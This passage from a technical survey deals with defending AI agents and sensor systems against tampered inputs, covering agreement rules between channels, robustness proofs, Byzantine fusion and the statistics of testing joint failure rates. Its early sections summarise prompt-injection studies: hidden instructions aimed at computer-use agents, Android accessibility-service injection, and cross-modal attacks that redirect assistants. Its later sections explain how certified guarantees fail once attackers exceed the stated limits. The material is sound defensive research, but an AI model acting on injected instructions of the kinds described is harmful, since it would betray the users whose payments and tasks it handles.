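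Other evidence suggests that a second input can help even without an agreement rule. *RedTeamCUA* (2025) found that hidden instructions succeeded substantially less often against nearly all the computer-use agents tested when the agents received the accessibility tree as well as the screenshot. It suggests that models recognize such instructions more easily as text, which fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the altered tree was less effective than the altered screenshot. The protection comes from recognizing the attack, so it doesn't require the two inputs to differ. *RedTeamCUA* also notes that accessibility trees aren't always available and don't consistently help agents with ordinary tasks.

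The accessibility tree can also expose an agent to attacks that the screenshot doesn't. *Not an A11y* (2026), which studies agents on Android phones, treats everything from the accessibility service as untrusted. An attacker can place instructions in notifications, calendar entries, contact details or elements that aren't visible on the screen. A rule that requires the accessibility tree and a text reader to agree should stop a claim that appears only in an invisible element, but not one in a notification that both channels can read.

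An attacker can also use different methods on the image and the text. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Multimodal Agents via Cross-Modal Prompt Injection*, attacked two assistants, one for recipes and one for poetry, each built on two different models. They hid an instruction in a document that the assistant consulted, made small changes to the accompanying image and added an optimized command to the user's request. They aimed to make the assistant do an unrelated task, such as judging whether a text was positive or negative.

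On average, the full attack succeeded about 90% of the time on that task. Without the changes to the image, it succeeded 72% of the time, and without the optimized command, 71%. The hidden instruction remained in the document in all three conditions. Each addition made the attack stronger, but it often worked with only one of them. The experiment also lets the attacker edit the user's request, which a fraudulent printing firm that controls only a web page can't do.

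Wang and colleagues then tested one defence for each kind of input. Inserting a reminder of the assistant's proper role into the document reduced the average attack success rate from 90% to 84%. Blurring the image reduced it to 88%, and using both defences reduced it to 81%. If each defence stops the same share of attacks with or without the other, multiplying the shares of attacks that get past each one also predicts 81%.

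The predicted and measured rates match closely only on average. For the recipe assistant built on the model Qwen2-VL, multiplication predicts a success rate of about 80% with both defences, but the measured rate was 86%. That is higher than the 82% measured with the reminder alone, although the difference may be due to chance. For the poetry assistant built on Phi-3.5-vision, the predicted rate is about 75%, and the measured rate was 71%.

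## Proofs that cover tampering with several channels at once

Wang and colleagues could test their defences only against attacks they had built, and the next attacker may use a different one. A *robustness proof* is a mathematical guarantee that a decision stays the same under any manipulation within a stated limit, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Most such proofs cover one kind of input. If a system reads two kinds, proving a limit for each separately doesn't always make it safe against an attacker who changes both.

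### Two safe changes that are unsafe together

Suppose an agent may pay a supplier whose risk score is at most 10 if the score comes from a credit check, or at most 8 if it comes from a sanctions screen. The agent receives a record that gives the score and its source, but other software may have attached the wrong source, and the score may have changed by up to 1 since it was calculated.

The record shows a score of 7.5 from a credit check.

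| Error in the record | Highest possible true score | Correct threshold | Safe to pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Score has drifted | 8.5 | 10 | Yes |
| Source is wrong | 7.5 | 8 | Yes |
| Both | 8.5 | 8 | No |

A designer could prove that drift alone can't make this payment unsafe, and that a wrong source alone can't either. Both proofs would be correct, but the payment can still be unsafe when the two errors occur together. Delattre, Wang and Cao (2026), in *CAGE*, call this a joint gap. If the threshold is q, the wrong source lowers it by Δ and the score drifts by up to ε, the gap contains every x for which

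q − Δ − ε < x ≤ the smaller of q − Δ and q − ε

In the example, these are the scores above 7 and up to 8. The gap is as wide as the smaller of Δ and ε, so it always exists if both errors are possible.

Proofs that cover tampering with one input at a time can miss a joint attack when one input affects how the other is interpreted. Separate checkers under an agreement rule avoid this problem if each reads only its own input. For example, a proof that no permitted change to the screenshot can make the text reader confirm a wrong total still holds if the attacker also tampers with the DOM, because the text reader never sees the DOM. When one model or rule interprets both inputs together, as in a fused camera and lidar detector, the proof has to cover joint changes.

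In Delattre and colleagues' tests, typically between 3.5% and 12% of records fell into a joint gap. One test used the income ceilings of a French housing scheme, which vary by zone. Of 20,000 generated cases, 1,773 fell into the gap, and a check that took each record at face value approved all 1,773. But the zone in this test describes the applicant's situation and isn't a label that an agent's software might mix up. The researchers also searched published tool descriptions for thresholds that depend on a record's source. They found 31 candidates but confirmed none. Nobody yet knows how often real agents encounter such a gap.

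### How CAGE checks the combined changes

CAGE is a gate that decides whether an agent may act on a record. It lists every version of the record's categories that differs from the original by a set number of errors, normally one. For each version, it tests the worst numbers that the drift limit permits, and it allows the action only if every version passes.

For the payment above, CAGE tests the score of 8.5 against both thresholds. The score passes for a credit check but fails for a sanctions screen, so CAGE sends the payment to a person. Any gate that is never wrong within these limits must do the same, because it can't determine whether the record is accurate. If the record was correct, sending the payment to a person is a false refusal.

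When the policy consists of simple numeric limits written as code, CAGE can test it exactly. Otherwise, developers train a neural network to imitate the policy. One version of CAGE uses a network whose output can't change by more than its numeric inputs do. This version allows an action only if the output is above zero by more than the drift limit for every version of the categories. Another version uses randomized smoothing, which the next part explains. In both versions, the proof covers only the network's decision, so CAGE can certify an unsafe action if the network has learned the policy wrongly.

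The table shows results from a benchmark with known answers. The false-allow rate is how often a gate allows actions that are unsafe somewhere within the limits. The last column covers actions that are safe throughout the limits.

| Gate | False-allow rate | Safe actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy applied to the record as received | 30% | – |
| CAGE, exact | 0% | 100% |
| CAGE, limited network | 0% | about 65% |
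| CAGE, smoothing | 0% | about 2% |

The zero for the limited network is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.2%. In five other settings, no version allowed an unsafe action. The smoothing version, with more samples, allowed 6.5 to 34% of the safe ones, and the limited network allowed 27 to 100%. (The paper also lists 22 to 34% for the exact version on the housing rules. This is probably a share of all cases, since the exact version allows every action that is safe throughout the limits.)

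The limited network did worse in a test on card payments, where 8.2% of the actions it allowed were unsafe within the limits. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to errors in what the network had learned. In the same test, a language model acting as judge allowed 92% of the payments that looked safe but weren't safe throughout the limits. Telling the model the exact limits reduced this to 44% on average, but the figure ranged from 0% to 100% with harmless changes in the wording of the instructions.

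On ordinary traffic, the exact version let 57% of card payments and 46% of server-monitoring decisions go ahead without a person, while the network versions let only 2 to 14% go ahead. The check takes under a microsecond for the exact version and at most 132 milliseconds for smoothing.

### Randomized smoothing

Researchers often can't analyse a large neural network directly, so they prove something about how it votes on noisy copies of an input:

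1. Make thousands of copies of the input and add different random noise to each.
2. Run the network on every copy and count how many give a particular answer, such as "unsafe".
3. Reduce that share slightly to allow for sampling error.
4. Calculate how far the share could fall if an attacker changed the original input by the permitted amount.
5. If it would stay above the decision threshold, no permitted change can reverse the answer.

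The fourth step works because a small change to the input hardly changes the set of noisy copies. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the attacker changes the input by at most ε, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. A share p can then fall no lower than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If 90% of copies give the answer "unsafe" and ε equals σ, at least 61% will still give it after the attack. With a majority vote, the answer can't change.

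Now suppose the network reads two inputs, each with its own noise. The two changes combine like the shorter sides of a right triangle, so the formula uses

√((ε₁/σ₁)² + (ε₂/σ₂)²)

in place of ε/σ. If each change is as large as its noise, this comes to 1.41, and the share could fall from 90% to 45%. Either change alone leaves a guaranteed majority, but both together may not.

The guarantee applies only to the vote over the noisy copies, not to the network's answer on the original input alone. An agent therefore has to produce those copies every time it decides.

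### Images with text

Text has no numeric scale on which to add noise, so smoothing replaces randomly chosen tokens. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives the guarantee for an attacker who changes an image and its text together.

The proof assumes the worst network that fits the measured share of "unsafe" answers, which is one that gives those answers to the noisy copies that tampering makes rarer. The calculation therefore ranks all possible copies by how much more likely tampering makes them, and assigns "unsafe" answers from the bottom of the ranking until they make up the measured share. The guaranteed share of "unsafe" answers is the probability of getting one of those copies after the attack.

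For an image with text, the ranking depends on the product of two ratios, one for the image and one for the text. Ranking images and texts separately picks out different copies than ranking them by this product, so a proof for each input doesn't give a proof for both together, even though the image noise and the text noise are independent.

The experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that flags unsafe content, and 400 memes whose picture and text it classified as safe separately but unsafe together. The attacker could alter pixels and append tokens to the text. The table averages the proven limits over 100 memes, chosen because at least one method proved a limit above zero for each.

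| Method | Change to the image | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint proof is only slightly weaker than either separate proof. But its two averages don't apply at once, because the image limit of 3.76 is for a single added token. Against an image change of 0.5 and three added tokens, the joint method proved that 38% of the memes would still be flagged. With five or more added tokens, it proved almost nothing.

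The image limit is also small. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, a change of 3.76 could switch about 14 values from one extreme to the other, or alter each of 150,000 values by about 0.01. Adding a zero to an invoice total would probably exceed this limit.

When the attacker could replace tokens anywhere in the text, the average joint limit fell to 0.33 tokens. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two tokens is often enough to switch the model's decision.

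These guarantees also depend on a very low threshold. The filter flags a meme if more than about 5 in 100,000 of its noisy copies look unsafe, which makes it hard for an attacker to get an unsafe meme through. But the filter also flags a harmless meme if even one in 10,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe.

The full calculation took about 500 seconds per meme on an Nvidia H100 chip, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone. A faster version took 44 seconds but proved smaller limits, and even that is too slow for an agent that has to check every click.

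### Camera with lidar

COMMIT, by Huang and colleagues, covers a physical change that affects two sensors at once. The attacker chooses the angle or distance of the car ahead, and the camera image and lidar points both change to match. The proof doesn't depend on the sensors failing independently, because it accounts for the physical change that could make them fail together.

To cover angles from −30 to 30 degrees, COMMIT divides the range into 600 steps and runs the detector on 1,000 noisy copies at each step. It then measures how much the image and the lidar points change from one step to the next, and combines the two changes with the Pythagorean formula. This gives a lower limit on the detector's confidence at every angle in between, and the limit holds with 95% statistical confidence. The method assumes that the distortion within each step is greatest at the ends, which Huang and colleagues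 checked by experiment but didn't prove.

The COMMIT tests covered five detectors in a driving simulator, with 62 scenes for each kind of change. The table shows the share of scenes in which COMMIT proved that the detector would always find the car with at least 80% confidence.

| Detector | Sensors | Any rotation up to 25 degrees | Any distance from 10 to 15 metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 76% | 27% |
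| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50% | 61% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% |
| MVX-Net | Both | 100% | 85% |

A second sensor doesn't guarantee a better result. CLOCs did worse than the camera-only detector on rotation, and FocalsConv did worse on distance. Huang and colleagues suggest that FocalsConv relies heavily on the image.

Locating the car, as opposed to just finding it, requires the predicted outline to overlap the true one sufficiently. COMMIT could prove that this would hold throughout these ranges only for CLOCs, in 68% of scenes for rotation and 48% for distance.

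The rotation proof requires running the detector 600,000 times per scene, though engineers can do this before the car goes on the road. The images were only 64 by 87 pixels, so a full-size camera image would probably need much more computation.

### Counting compromised sensors

A different kind of guarantee limits only how many sensors the attacker can manipulate. Those sensors may report anything the attacker likes, in full coordination, and the guarantee doesn't use probabilities of failure.

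Keith Marzullo's interval fusion is an early example. Each sensor reports a range that contains the true value if the sensor is working properly. If at most f of n sensors are compromised, the true value must lie in at least n − f of the ranges. The method finds every point that lies in at least n − f ranges and reports the span from the lowest to the highest.

Suppose four sensors measure the distance to an obstacle and at most one is compromised. Sensor A reports 46 to 50 metres, B reports 47 to 51, C reports 45 to 49, and D, which an attacker controls, reports 80 to 84. Only the points from 47 to 49 lie in three ranges, so that is the result, and the false reading has no effect. If the attacker instead has D report 48.5 to 52.5, the result widens to 47 to 50 but still contains the true distance.

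The guarantee no longer holds when two sensors are compromised. If B and D both report 49.5 to 53.5 metres, the only points in three ranges are those from 49.5 to 50. The uncompromised sensors, A and C, place the obstacle between 46 and 49 metres, so the result is wrong, and it contains no sign of the error.

The designer could allow for two compromised sensors by accepting points that lie in as few as two ranges. But if B and D then both report 80 to 84, the result runs from 46 to 84 metres, which is too wide to be useful. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) notes that interval fusion has worst-case performance guarantees when at most a third of the sensors are faulty.

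Secure state estimation, which reconstructs a system's true condition from partly falsified readings, can work with a simple majority. In *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021), an attacker controls at most q of N sensors. The method averages the readings in every possible group of N − q sensors and measures how far the furthest reading in each group is from that group's average. The group where this distance is smallest is the most consistent, and its average is used as the estimate.

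The method needs N to be at least 2q + 1, so that every group contains an honest sensor. Suppose honest readings are never off by more than 1 metre. In a group of only honest sensors, no reading is more than 2 metres from the average. The chosen group is at least as consistent as that one and contains an honest reading, so its average is within 3 metres of the truth, whatever the attacker does.

The set of compromised sensors can change over time. In *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021), vehicles share measurements, and any of them may turn malicious at some point, provided that not too many do so at the same moment. According to *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors*, earlier work showed that when many sensors vote on a yes-or-no question, the chance of a wrong decision can keep shrinking exponentially only if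 the attacker controls fewer than half of them.

An invoice agent needs fewer untampered channels than a car does. The car needs a distance estimate even while under attack, but the agent can refuse to pay, so one untampered channel that detects the false total is enough.

These methods don't assume that sensors fail independently, but the designer still has to justify the limit on how many an attacker can control. Counting devices or file formats can be misleading. For example, one author controls a web page's code, pixels and accessibility tree, so a dishonest author compromises all three channels.

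### Attackers who exceed the limits

The guarantees can fail soon after an attacker exceeds the stated limit. Delattre and colleagues tested CAGE with a drift limit of 0.10, on a scale where most quantities run from 0 to 1. When the drift reached 0.11, 4.6% of the actions CAGE allowed were unsafe in a finance task and 8.3% in a server-monitoring task. At 0.50, at least 98% were unsafe in both tasks. When two categories were wrong instead of one, the rates were 13% and 30%.

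A record can exceed the limit even without an attacker. About 5% of risk scores for the same payment card had drifted by more than 0.10 after about ten seconds, so Delattre and colleagues recommend recalculating scores just before the decision. An invented record can be much further from the truth, and in their test the gate approved all of the most extreme ones.

The smoothing proofs apply to an attacker who can make only small changes. Khazraei and colleagues point out that an attacker who has taken over a sensor has no reason to keep the changes small, so they set no limit on how far the false images can differ from the real ones. In attacks designed to avoid detection, the false readings typically move further from the truth over time.

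COMMIT's proofs are limited by the type of change as well as its size. They cover a car that turns or moves, but not a small change of shape like the one Cao and colleagues made to their traffic cone.

Even within its limits, a robustness proof doesn't guarantee that the evidence is true. A perfectly robust text reader will still report whatever total is printed on a fraudulent invoice.

### A source outside the attacker's reach

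Sensor systems need an honest majority largely because nobody knows which sensors are compromised. If the designer knows that a particular channel is honest, an attacker who controls all the others still can't get a false claim past the agreement rule, provided that the honest channel can detect that the claim is false.

A text reader can't serve as the trusted channel, because an attacker can design a page that it always gets wrong. If attackers can't alter a channel's inputs, they can't raise its error rate this way, so the joint failure rate stays at or below that channel's error rate even if every other channel fails.

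The attacker can still choose which falsehood to present. Suppose the agent compares each invoice with the printer's quotes in the user's own files. If those files contain an old quote for $4,800, a fraudster who knows about it can ask for exactly that amount. The relevant error rate for the trusted channel is therefore its worst case, not its average.

*Secure Fusion Estimation Against FDI Sensor Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) assumes that an attacker can't falsify certain "strong-defense" sensors, and uses them to help recover the true state from the weaker ones. It suggests using an attack detector to choose as strong-defense sensors those that appear least likely to have been tampered with.

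That is a much weaker basis for trust, because a careful attacker like the one Khazraei and colleagues studied can sometimes get past any such detector. The designer needs a separate reason to believe the attacker can't reach the sensor, such as a physically separate connection.

As with Xia's electricity meters, we also have to trust everything between the source and the decision. CAGE, for example, depends on the software that builds its records. When Delattre and colleagues corrupted a field in 40% of records at that stage, a gate that trusted the records approved unsafe actions 1.7% of the time.

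A trusted source also protects only the facts it covers. The evidence-carrying agent relies on the browser's record of where a page came from, but that record can't be used to confirm an invoice's total.

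## How a product bound is tested and how many trials it takes

If no proof or trusted source covers a fact, the designer has to estimate the joint failure rate by testing, and ruling out very rare failures takes an enormous number of cases. The best practical argument for the product bound is that it makes such tests feasible, since checking an error rate of one in a thousand takes far fewer cases than checking a joint failure rate of one in a million.

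### The case for testing channels separately

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, make this argument for Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They estimate that human drivers have one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and assume that society will demand a rate a thousand times lower from machines. A car that averages one fatal accident per billion hours has a 37% chance of completing a billion-hour test without one, so a convincing test has to be longer. Even a billion hours is about as much as 3.3 million American drivers drive in a year.

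Their alternative is to build three subsystems that use different technologies. Each classifies the situation as dangerous or not, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report a "ghost", a danger that doesn't exist. The majority vote is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of error at once.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't assume that these errors are fully independent. They call two errors *one-sided c-approximately independent* if

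P(both occur) ≤ c × P(first occurs) × P(second occurs)

With c = 1, the errors coincide no more often than the product implies, and with c = 10, they may coincide up to ten times as often. The condition is one-sided because errors that coincide less often than the product implies do no harm.

Suppose each subsystem's rate of misses and its rate of ghosts are both at most p. There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of error, so

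P(the majority errs) ≤ 6cp²

A condition on pairs is enough here because two errors are enough to defeat the majority. For two channels under an agreement rule, the bound is cp². Requiring a third channel to agree can't raise that bound, but claiming a bound near p³ would need a condition on all three channels together.

If c is 1, the target of one in a billion hours requires p to be about one in 77,000 hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that on the order of 10⁵ examples are enough, instead of 10⁹. For 95% confidence, each subsystem would need to run for about 230,000 hours without an error, while a direct test of the whole system would need 3 billion error-free hours.

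The argument also holds with a fair amount of dependence between subsystems, because the required test length grows only with the square root of c. At c = 100, it would rise to 2.3 million hours per subsystem.

They expect c to be small because the sensors tend to fail in different ways. Radar works in bad weather but irrelevant metal objects can confuse it, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but a camera tends to miss objects in fog, whereas lidar tends to report ghosts when particles in the air reflect its light. Misses and ghosts are counted separately, so these two errors don't count as a joint failure. Even if several sensors did report ghosts in fog, the car would already be driving slowly, so an unnecessary stop would be less dangerous.

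These are good reasons to combine the sensors, and they could even produce the negative covariance that Littlewood and Miller's model allows. But they cover only the causes of failure that the designers thought of. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give no value for c and no way to measure it.

Mobileye repeated this argument in later publications. *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes two subsystems instead of three, one using cameras and the other using radar and lidar. It says that validating them separately can take tens of thousands of hours instead of millions. It also quotes Shashua, the chief executive, comparing the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment. An undated page on Mobileye's website describes the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the subsystems' probabilities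 of missing it. Neither source reports how often the two subsystems failed together.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, argue that a self-driving system must not only have a low failure rate but also eliminate unreasonable risk. This second requirement doesn't help to establish c.

### Measuring c takes as long as testing the whole system

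For two channels, c is subsystem B's error rate when subsystem A errs, divided by B's ordinary error rate. A tester could therefore collect cases in which A errs and count how often B errs too.

Testing B on the errors A makes in ordinary driving gives a valid bound, but it takes as many hours as counting joint failures directly. If A makes p errors per hour, it makes about Np errors in N hours. If B errs on none of them, the 95% upper limit on its conditional error rate, c, is about 3/(Np). Multiplying by p gives an upper limit of about 3/N on the joint failure rate, the same limit the tester would get from seeing no joint failures in N hours. Accepting a larger c doesn't reduce the hours needed, because p then has to be smaller to meet the same joint target, which makes A's errors rarer.

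Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, reach the same conclusion for correlations. Under their most favourable assumptions, showing directly that a car's vision system is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Two independent subsystems would reduce this to about 52 million, but a correlation of just 0.01 between their errors would raise it to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough to justify using only 52 million frames would take about as much data as the direct test.

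As shown earlier, a given correlation matters more when the channels are more accurate. In terms of c, the relationship is

c = 1 + φ(1 − p)/p

For subsystems that each err once in 77,000 hours, a correlation of 0.01 corresponds to a c of about 775.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations of 0.57 to 0.74 between pairs of small neural networks that classified handwritten letters or tiny photographs. Training the two networks on separate data reduced the correlations most, while changing the architecture or the starting weights made almost no difference. Special training could bring the average correlation down to zero, but it made the networks less accurate. Giving the networks different views of three-dimensional digits, as a stand-in for different sensors, worked better than separating their training data, but the remaining correlation was too high to allow the hoped-for saving.

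Gottschalk and colleagues warn that these results don't carry over directly to cameras, lidar and radar. The networks also had high error rates. With letters, the most diverse pairs erred about 10% of the time and had a correlation of 0.58, which gives a c of only about 6. The same correlation between subsystems that err once in 77,000 hours would give a c of about 45,000. A designer therefore can't assume that c measured on an inaccurate prototype will stay the same once the channels improve.

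### What zero failures can show

If a channel fails with probability p, its chance of getting through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. After zero failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n, the value at which this chance is 5%. So the limit is about 1% after 300 trials without a failure and about 0.1% after 3,000.

Researchers often report a Wilson limit instead, which is an approximation that also works well when failures do occur. The upper end of a two-sided 95% Wilson interval after zero failures is

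3.84/(n + 3.84)

It is slightly higher than 3/n because a two-sided interval leaves only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

Suppose a tester runs 100 wrong invoice totals through a DOM parser and a text reader, and neither accepts any of them. The Wilson upper limit on each channel's failure rate is 3.7%. If the channels are independent, the joint failure rate is below 3.7% × 3.7%, or 0.14%. Each limit has a 2.5% chance of being too low, so the tester can claim the 0.14% bound with 95% confidence.

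The tester has also observed the joint event directly, with no joint failures in 100 cases. That supports an upper limit of 3.7%, about 27 times the product bound of 0.14%. Both calculations use the same data, so the whole difference comes from assuming independence. To reach 0.14% by counting joint failures, the tester would need about 2,800 cases without one.

The lower figure can easily be wrong. Suppose both channels fail on the same 2% of invoices. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing none of them, and the tester would then report a joint failure rate below 0.14% when the true rate is 2%.

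### Ways to reach one in ten thousand

Now suppose the designer wants to show that the joint failure rate of two channels is below one in 10,000.

| Test | Cases needed without a failure | What the result relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Count joint failures directly | 30,000 | The cases resemble those the agent will meet |
| Show that each channel errs less than 1% of the time | 370 per channel | The above, and the channels fail independently |
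| Show that A errs less than 1% of the time, then test B on cases that fool A | 370 for A and 370 for B | The cases that fool A in the test resemble those that will fool it in use |

The last two tests use 370 cases rather than 300 because each combines two limits, and both have to be right.

The direct test is also hard to pass. A system with a true joint failure rate of one in 20,000, half the allowed rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a joint failure. Allowing one joint failure raises the number of cases needed to about 47,000, and allowing two raises it to about 63,000.

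Testing B on cases that fool A doesn't require assuming that their errors are independent, but if A errs less than 1% of the time, finding 370 of its errors among ordinary invoices will take at least 37,000 invoices. The method still saves work if running B or checking its answers is expensive, because the tester needs B's answers only for the cases that fooled A.

The tester could instead create cases that fool A. Three hundred invoices with a faint decimal point might all fool the text reader, and if the DOM parser catches every one, its error rate on such invoices is below 1%. The test doesn't measure the parser's error rate on invoices with two amounts labelled "Total", which may be what usually fools the text reader in practice. The result also depends on which channel is chosen as A. Most of the images that He and colleagues made to fool the Metzen detector also fooled the Feinman detector,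 but not the other way round.

Testing more of the hard cases finds joint failures sooner, but the tester still needs a large sample. If 99% of invoices are easy, showing that joint failures are very rare among them takes about 30,000 more cases.

For software, though, 30,000 cases may not be a serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues report that their checkers and gate take less than 200 milliseconds per task. At that speed, a single computer could process 30,000 invoices in under two hours and 3 million in about a week. Assembling that many realistic invoices with known correct totals is harder. A program can generate them, but the result applies only to invoices like the ones it generates. Designers of invoice agents therefore need the product bound much less than designers of cars, who can't easily collect a billion hours of driving.

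### Testing at intermediate error rates

Zhang and colleagues' joint attacks couldn't reveal dependence between the checkers, because each checker either always failed or never did. Very low error rates also make dependence hard to detect. The table shows how many joint failures to expect in 200 cases if two channels have equal error rates.

| Error rate of each channel | Joint failures if independent | Joint failures if the correlation is 0.2 |
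|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 10% | 2 | 5.6 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.4 |

At an error rate of 50%, dependence between the channels adds ten joint failures, more than chance would usually add. At 1%, about two thirds of such tests would contain no joint failures, even though the channels are dependent.

A tester can reach intermediate error rates by making the cases harder, for instance by fading the print or adding more amounts to the page. Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments had suitable rates, with their most diverse networks each erring on about 34% of the photographs. If their errors had been independent, both networks would have erred on about 11% of the images, but the measured correlation of 0.65 implies about 26%. Statistical tests rejected independence for every pair of networks.

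They also checked whether difficulty explained the overlap. They sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the two networks were and measured the correlation within each group. The correlation fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group, which was still too high for independence, and was close to 1 in the most confident group. Multiplying the error rates within each group and averaging the results would therefore still have underestimated the joint failure rate.

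Such a test works best on one kind of case at a time, because a mixture can hide an attack that beats both channels, as in Xu's tests of desktop agents. A dependence found on hard cases means that the designer shouldn't multiply the error rates for ordinary cases without further evidence, but it can't be used to calculate a joint failure rate for those cases.

### Pooled and worst-category rates

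When no attack succeeds, pooling all the trials can make the upper limit on the error rate misleadingly low. The 0.22% Wilson limit for Zhang and colleagues' repaired gate comes from pooling 1,700 failed attempts, 100 for each of 17 attack types.

That figure applies to an attacker who picks one of the 17 types at random. For an attacker who picks the most effective type, the limit is 3.7% by the same formula, because the gate has survived only 100 attempts of that type. If one type gets through 3% of the time and the others never do, the pooled rate is 0.18%, which is within the 0.22% limit, but an attacker who always uses that type succeeds at 17 times the pooled rate.

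Even 3.7% is too low if it has to hold for whichever type turns out to be worst. The permitted risk of error then has to be divided among the 17 limits, as in the linear programme. With this step, called the Bonferroni correction, the limit that Zhang and colleagues calculate for each type rises from 2.6% to 7.0%. (These match one-sided Wilson limits, whereas their pooled 0.22% is two-sided, so the figures aren't quite comparable. Two-sided limits would be 3.7% and about 8%.)

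The researchers would have needed 1,700 attempts per type, or 28,900 in all, to lower the uncorrected limit for each type to 0.22%. But the extra attempts would have added little, because the checkers gave the same answer to every version of an attack.

Zero successes across the 17 types of attack doesn't show how well the gate would stop new types, because the 17 weren't a random sample of everything attackers might try. The researchers thought of them, and some had prompted the repairs. If the sample had been random, zero successes would show that at most about 16% of all types get through. A fair test of a repaired gate needs attacks that nobody used while repairing it.

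### Attackers who learn from failures

The zero-failure formula assumes independent trials, but an adaptive attacker uses each refusal to plan the next attempt. The tester should therefore treat a whole campaign of attempts as one trial. Showing that fewer than 1% of campaigns succeed takes 300 campaigns without a success, each using every permitted attempt.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, the attacker could change the details of an action, reword hidden instructions or switch to another strategy. An agent without protection allowed 47.3% of the attacks, so they at least worked against an easy target. But the researchers chose the attacker's strategies in advance, and they don't claim full robustness against adaptive attacks. The bound from such a test applies to attackers with similar skill, knowledge and number of attempts.

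Attackers can also adapt to a repair, as they did with Xia's electricity gate, so replaying old attacks afterwards isn't enough.

### Checking results as they come in

An ordinary confidence limit is valid if the tester decides in advance how many cases to run, but not if the tester keeps checking the results and stops when they look favorable.

Suppose the true joint failure rate is exactly 1%, and a team wants to claim that it is lower. The team runs 299 cases, which is enough if there are no failures. If there is a failure, it continues to 473 cases, enough for a test planned to allow one. If there are two, it continues to 628. Each of these tests has a 5% chance of passing wrongly when planned by itself. Running them in sequence raises the chance to about 9%, and if the team kept adding cases this way indefinitely, it would be certain to pass eventually.

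A betting method avoids this. The tester starts with an imaginary dollar and, on each case, bets half the current money that the channels won't fail together. The odds are fair for a joint failure rate of 1%, so the money grows by about 0.5% after each success and halves after each joint failure. If the true rate is 1% or more, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. If it reaches $20, the tester can reject a constant rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, however often they have checked the results.

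With this stake, the tester needs 595 cases if no joint failure occurs, and about 138 more for each one that does. Staking everything would take only 299 cases, but a single joint failure would leave the tester with nothing.

Bhardwaj and colleagues use bets of this kind to certify the reliability of a multi-agent system under continuous monitoring. They report that the method wrongly certified a system at most 4.71% of the time, whatever share of the money it staked. With the best possible stake, the method is identical to a sequential test that Abraham Wald published in 1945, which on average needs far fewer cases than a fixed-length test.

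The method doesn't assume that the agents fail independently. Successive cases don't have to be independent either, because the calculation needs only the probability of failure given everything that has happened so far. But reaching $20 shows only that the rate was below 1% at some point during the test. It doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay low when a new kind of fraud appears.

Monitoring an agent in use also requires somebody to find out which payments were wrong. In a joint failure all the channels agree, which triggers no alarm, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as a supplier's statement. Wrong proposals may be rare too. If one proposed total in 50 is wrong, 1.5 million payments will yield only 30,000 relevant cases. A designer can get results sooner by regularly sending the gate totals that are known to be wrong, with payment switched off.

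### A test protocol

The following protocol combines the methods above; it is not a published standard. It assumes an invoice agent, but the steps apply to other agreement rules.

1. Before testing, write down the fact to be confirmed, the kinds of cases, the target joint failure rate and the confidence level. State which channels one attacker could control and how many attempts that attacker gets.
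2. Fix the version of every checker, and set aside test cases that nobody has used to build or repair the checkers.
3. Run every channel on every case, even after one has rejected it, and record whether each confirmed, rejected or gave no answer. Record the values as well, so that different wrong totals don't count as a joint failure.
4. On ordinary cases, count joint failures and calculate the upper confidence limit from that count. Report the product of the error rates beside it, so that readers can see how much depends on independence.
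5. For every channel, collect the cases that fool it and measure how often they fool the others. Report where those cases came from.
6. Vary the difficulty until each channel errs on a substantial share of cases, and check for dependence within each kind of case.
7. Test each type of attack separately. Report the limit for the worst type, with a correction for the number of types, and don't replace it with a pooled rate.
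8. Let attackers who know the design build manipulations aimed at all channels at once, and count whole campaigns. Run the same attacks on a deliberately weakened gate. If they fail there too, their failure against the real gate is weak evidence.
9. For ordinary cases, base the safety claim on the joint count. If different teams tested different pairs of channels, use the linear programme to combine their results. Use the product only with separate evidence for independence. For attacks, claim no more than the results for the worst type and the strongest attacker support.
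10. Once the agent is in use, monitor joint failures with a method that allows repeated checks. After any change to a checker, repeat the joint tests and start the monitoring again.
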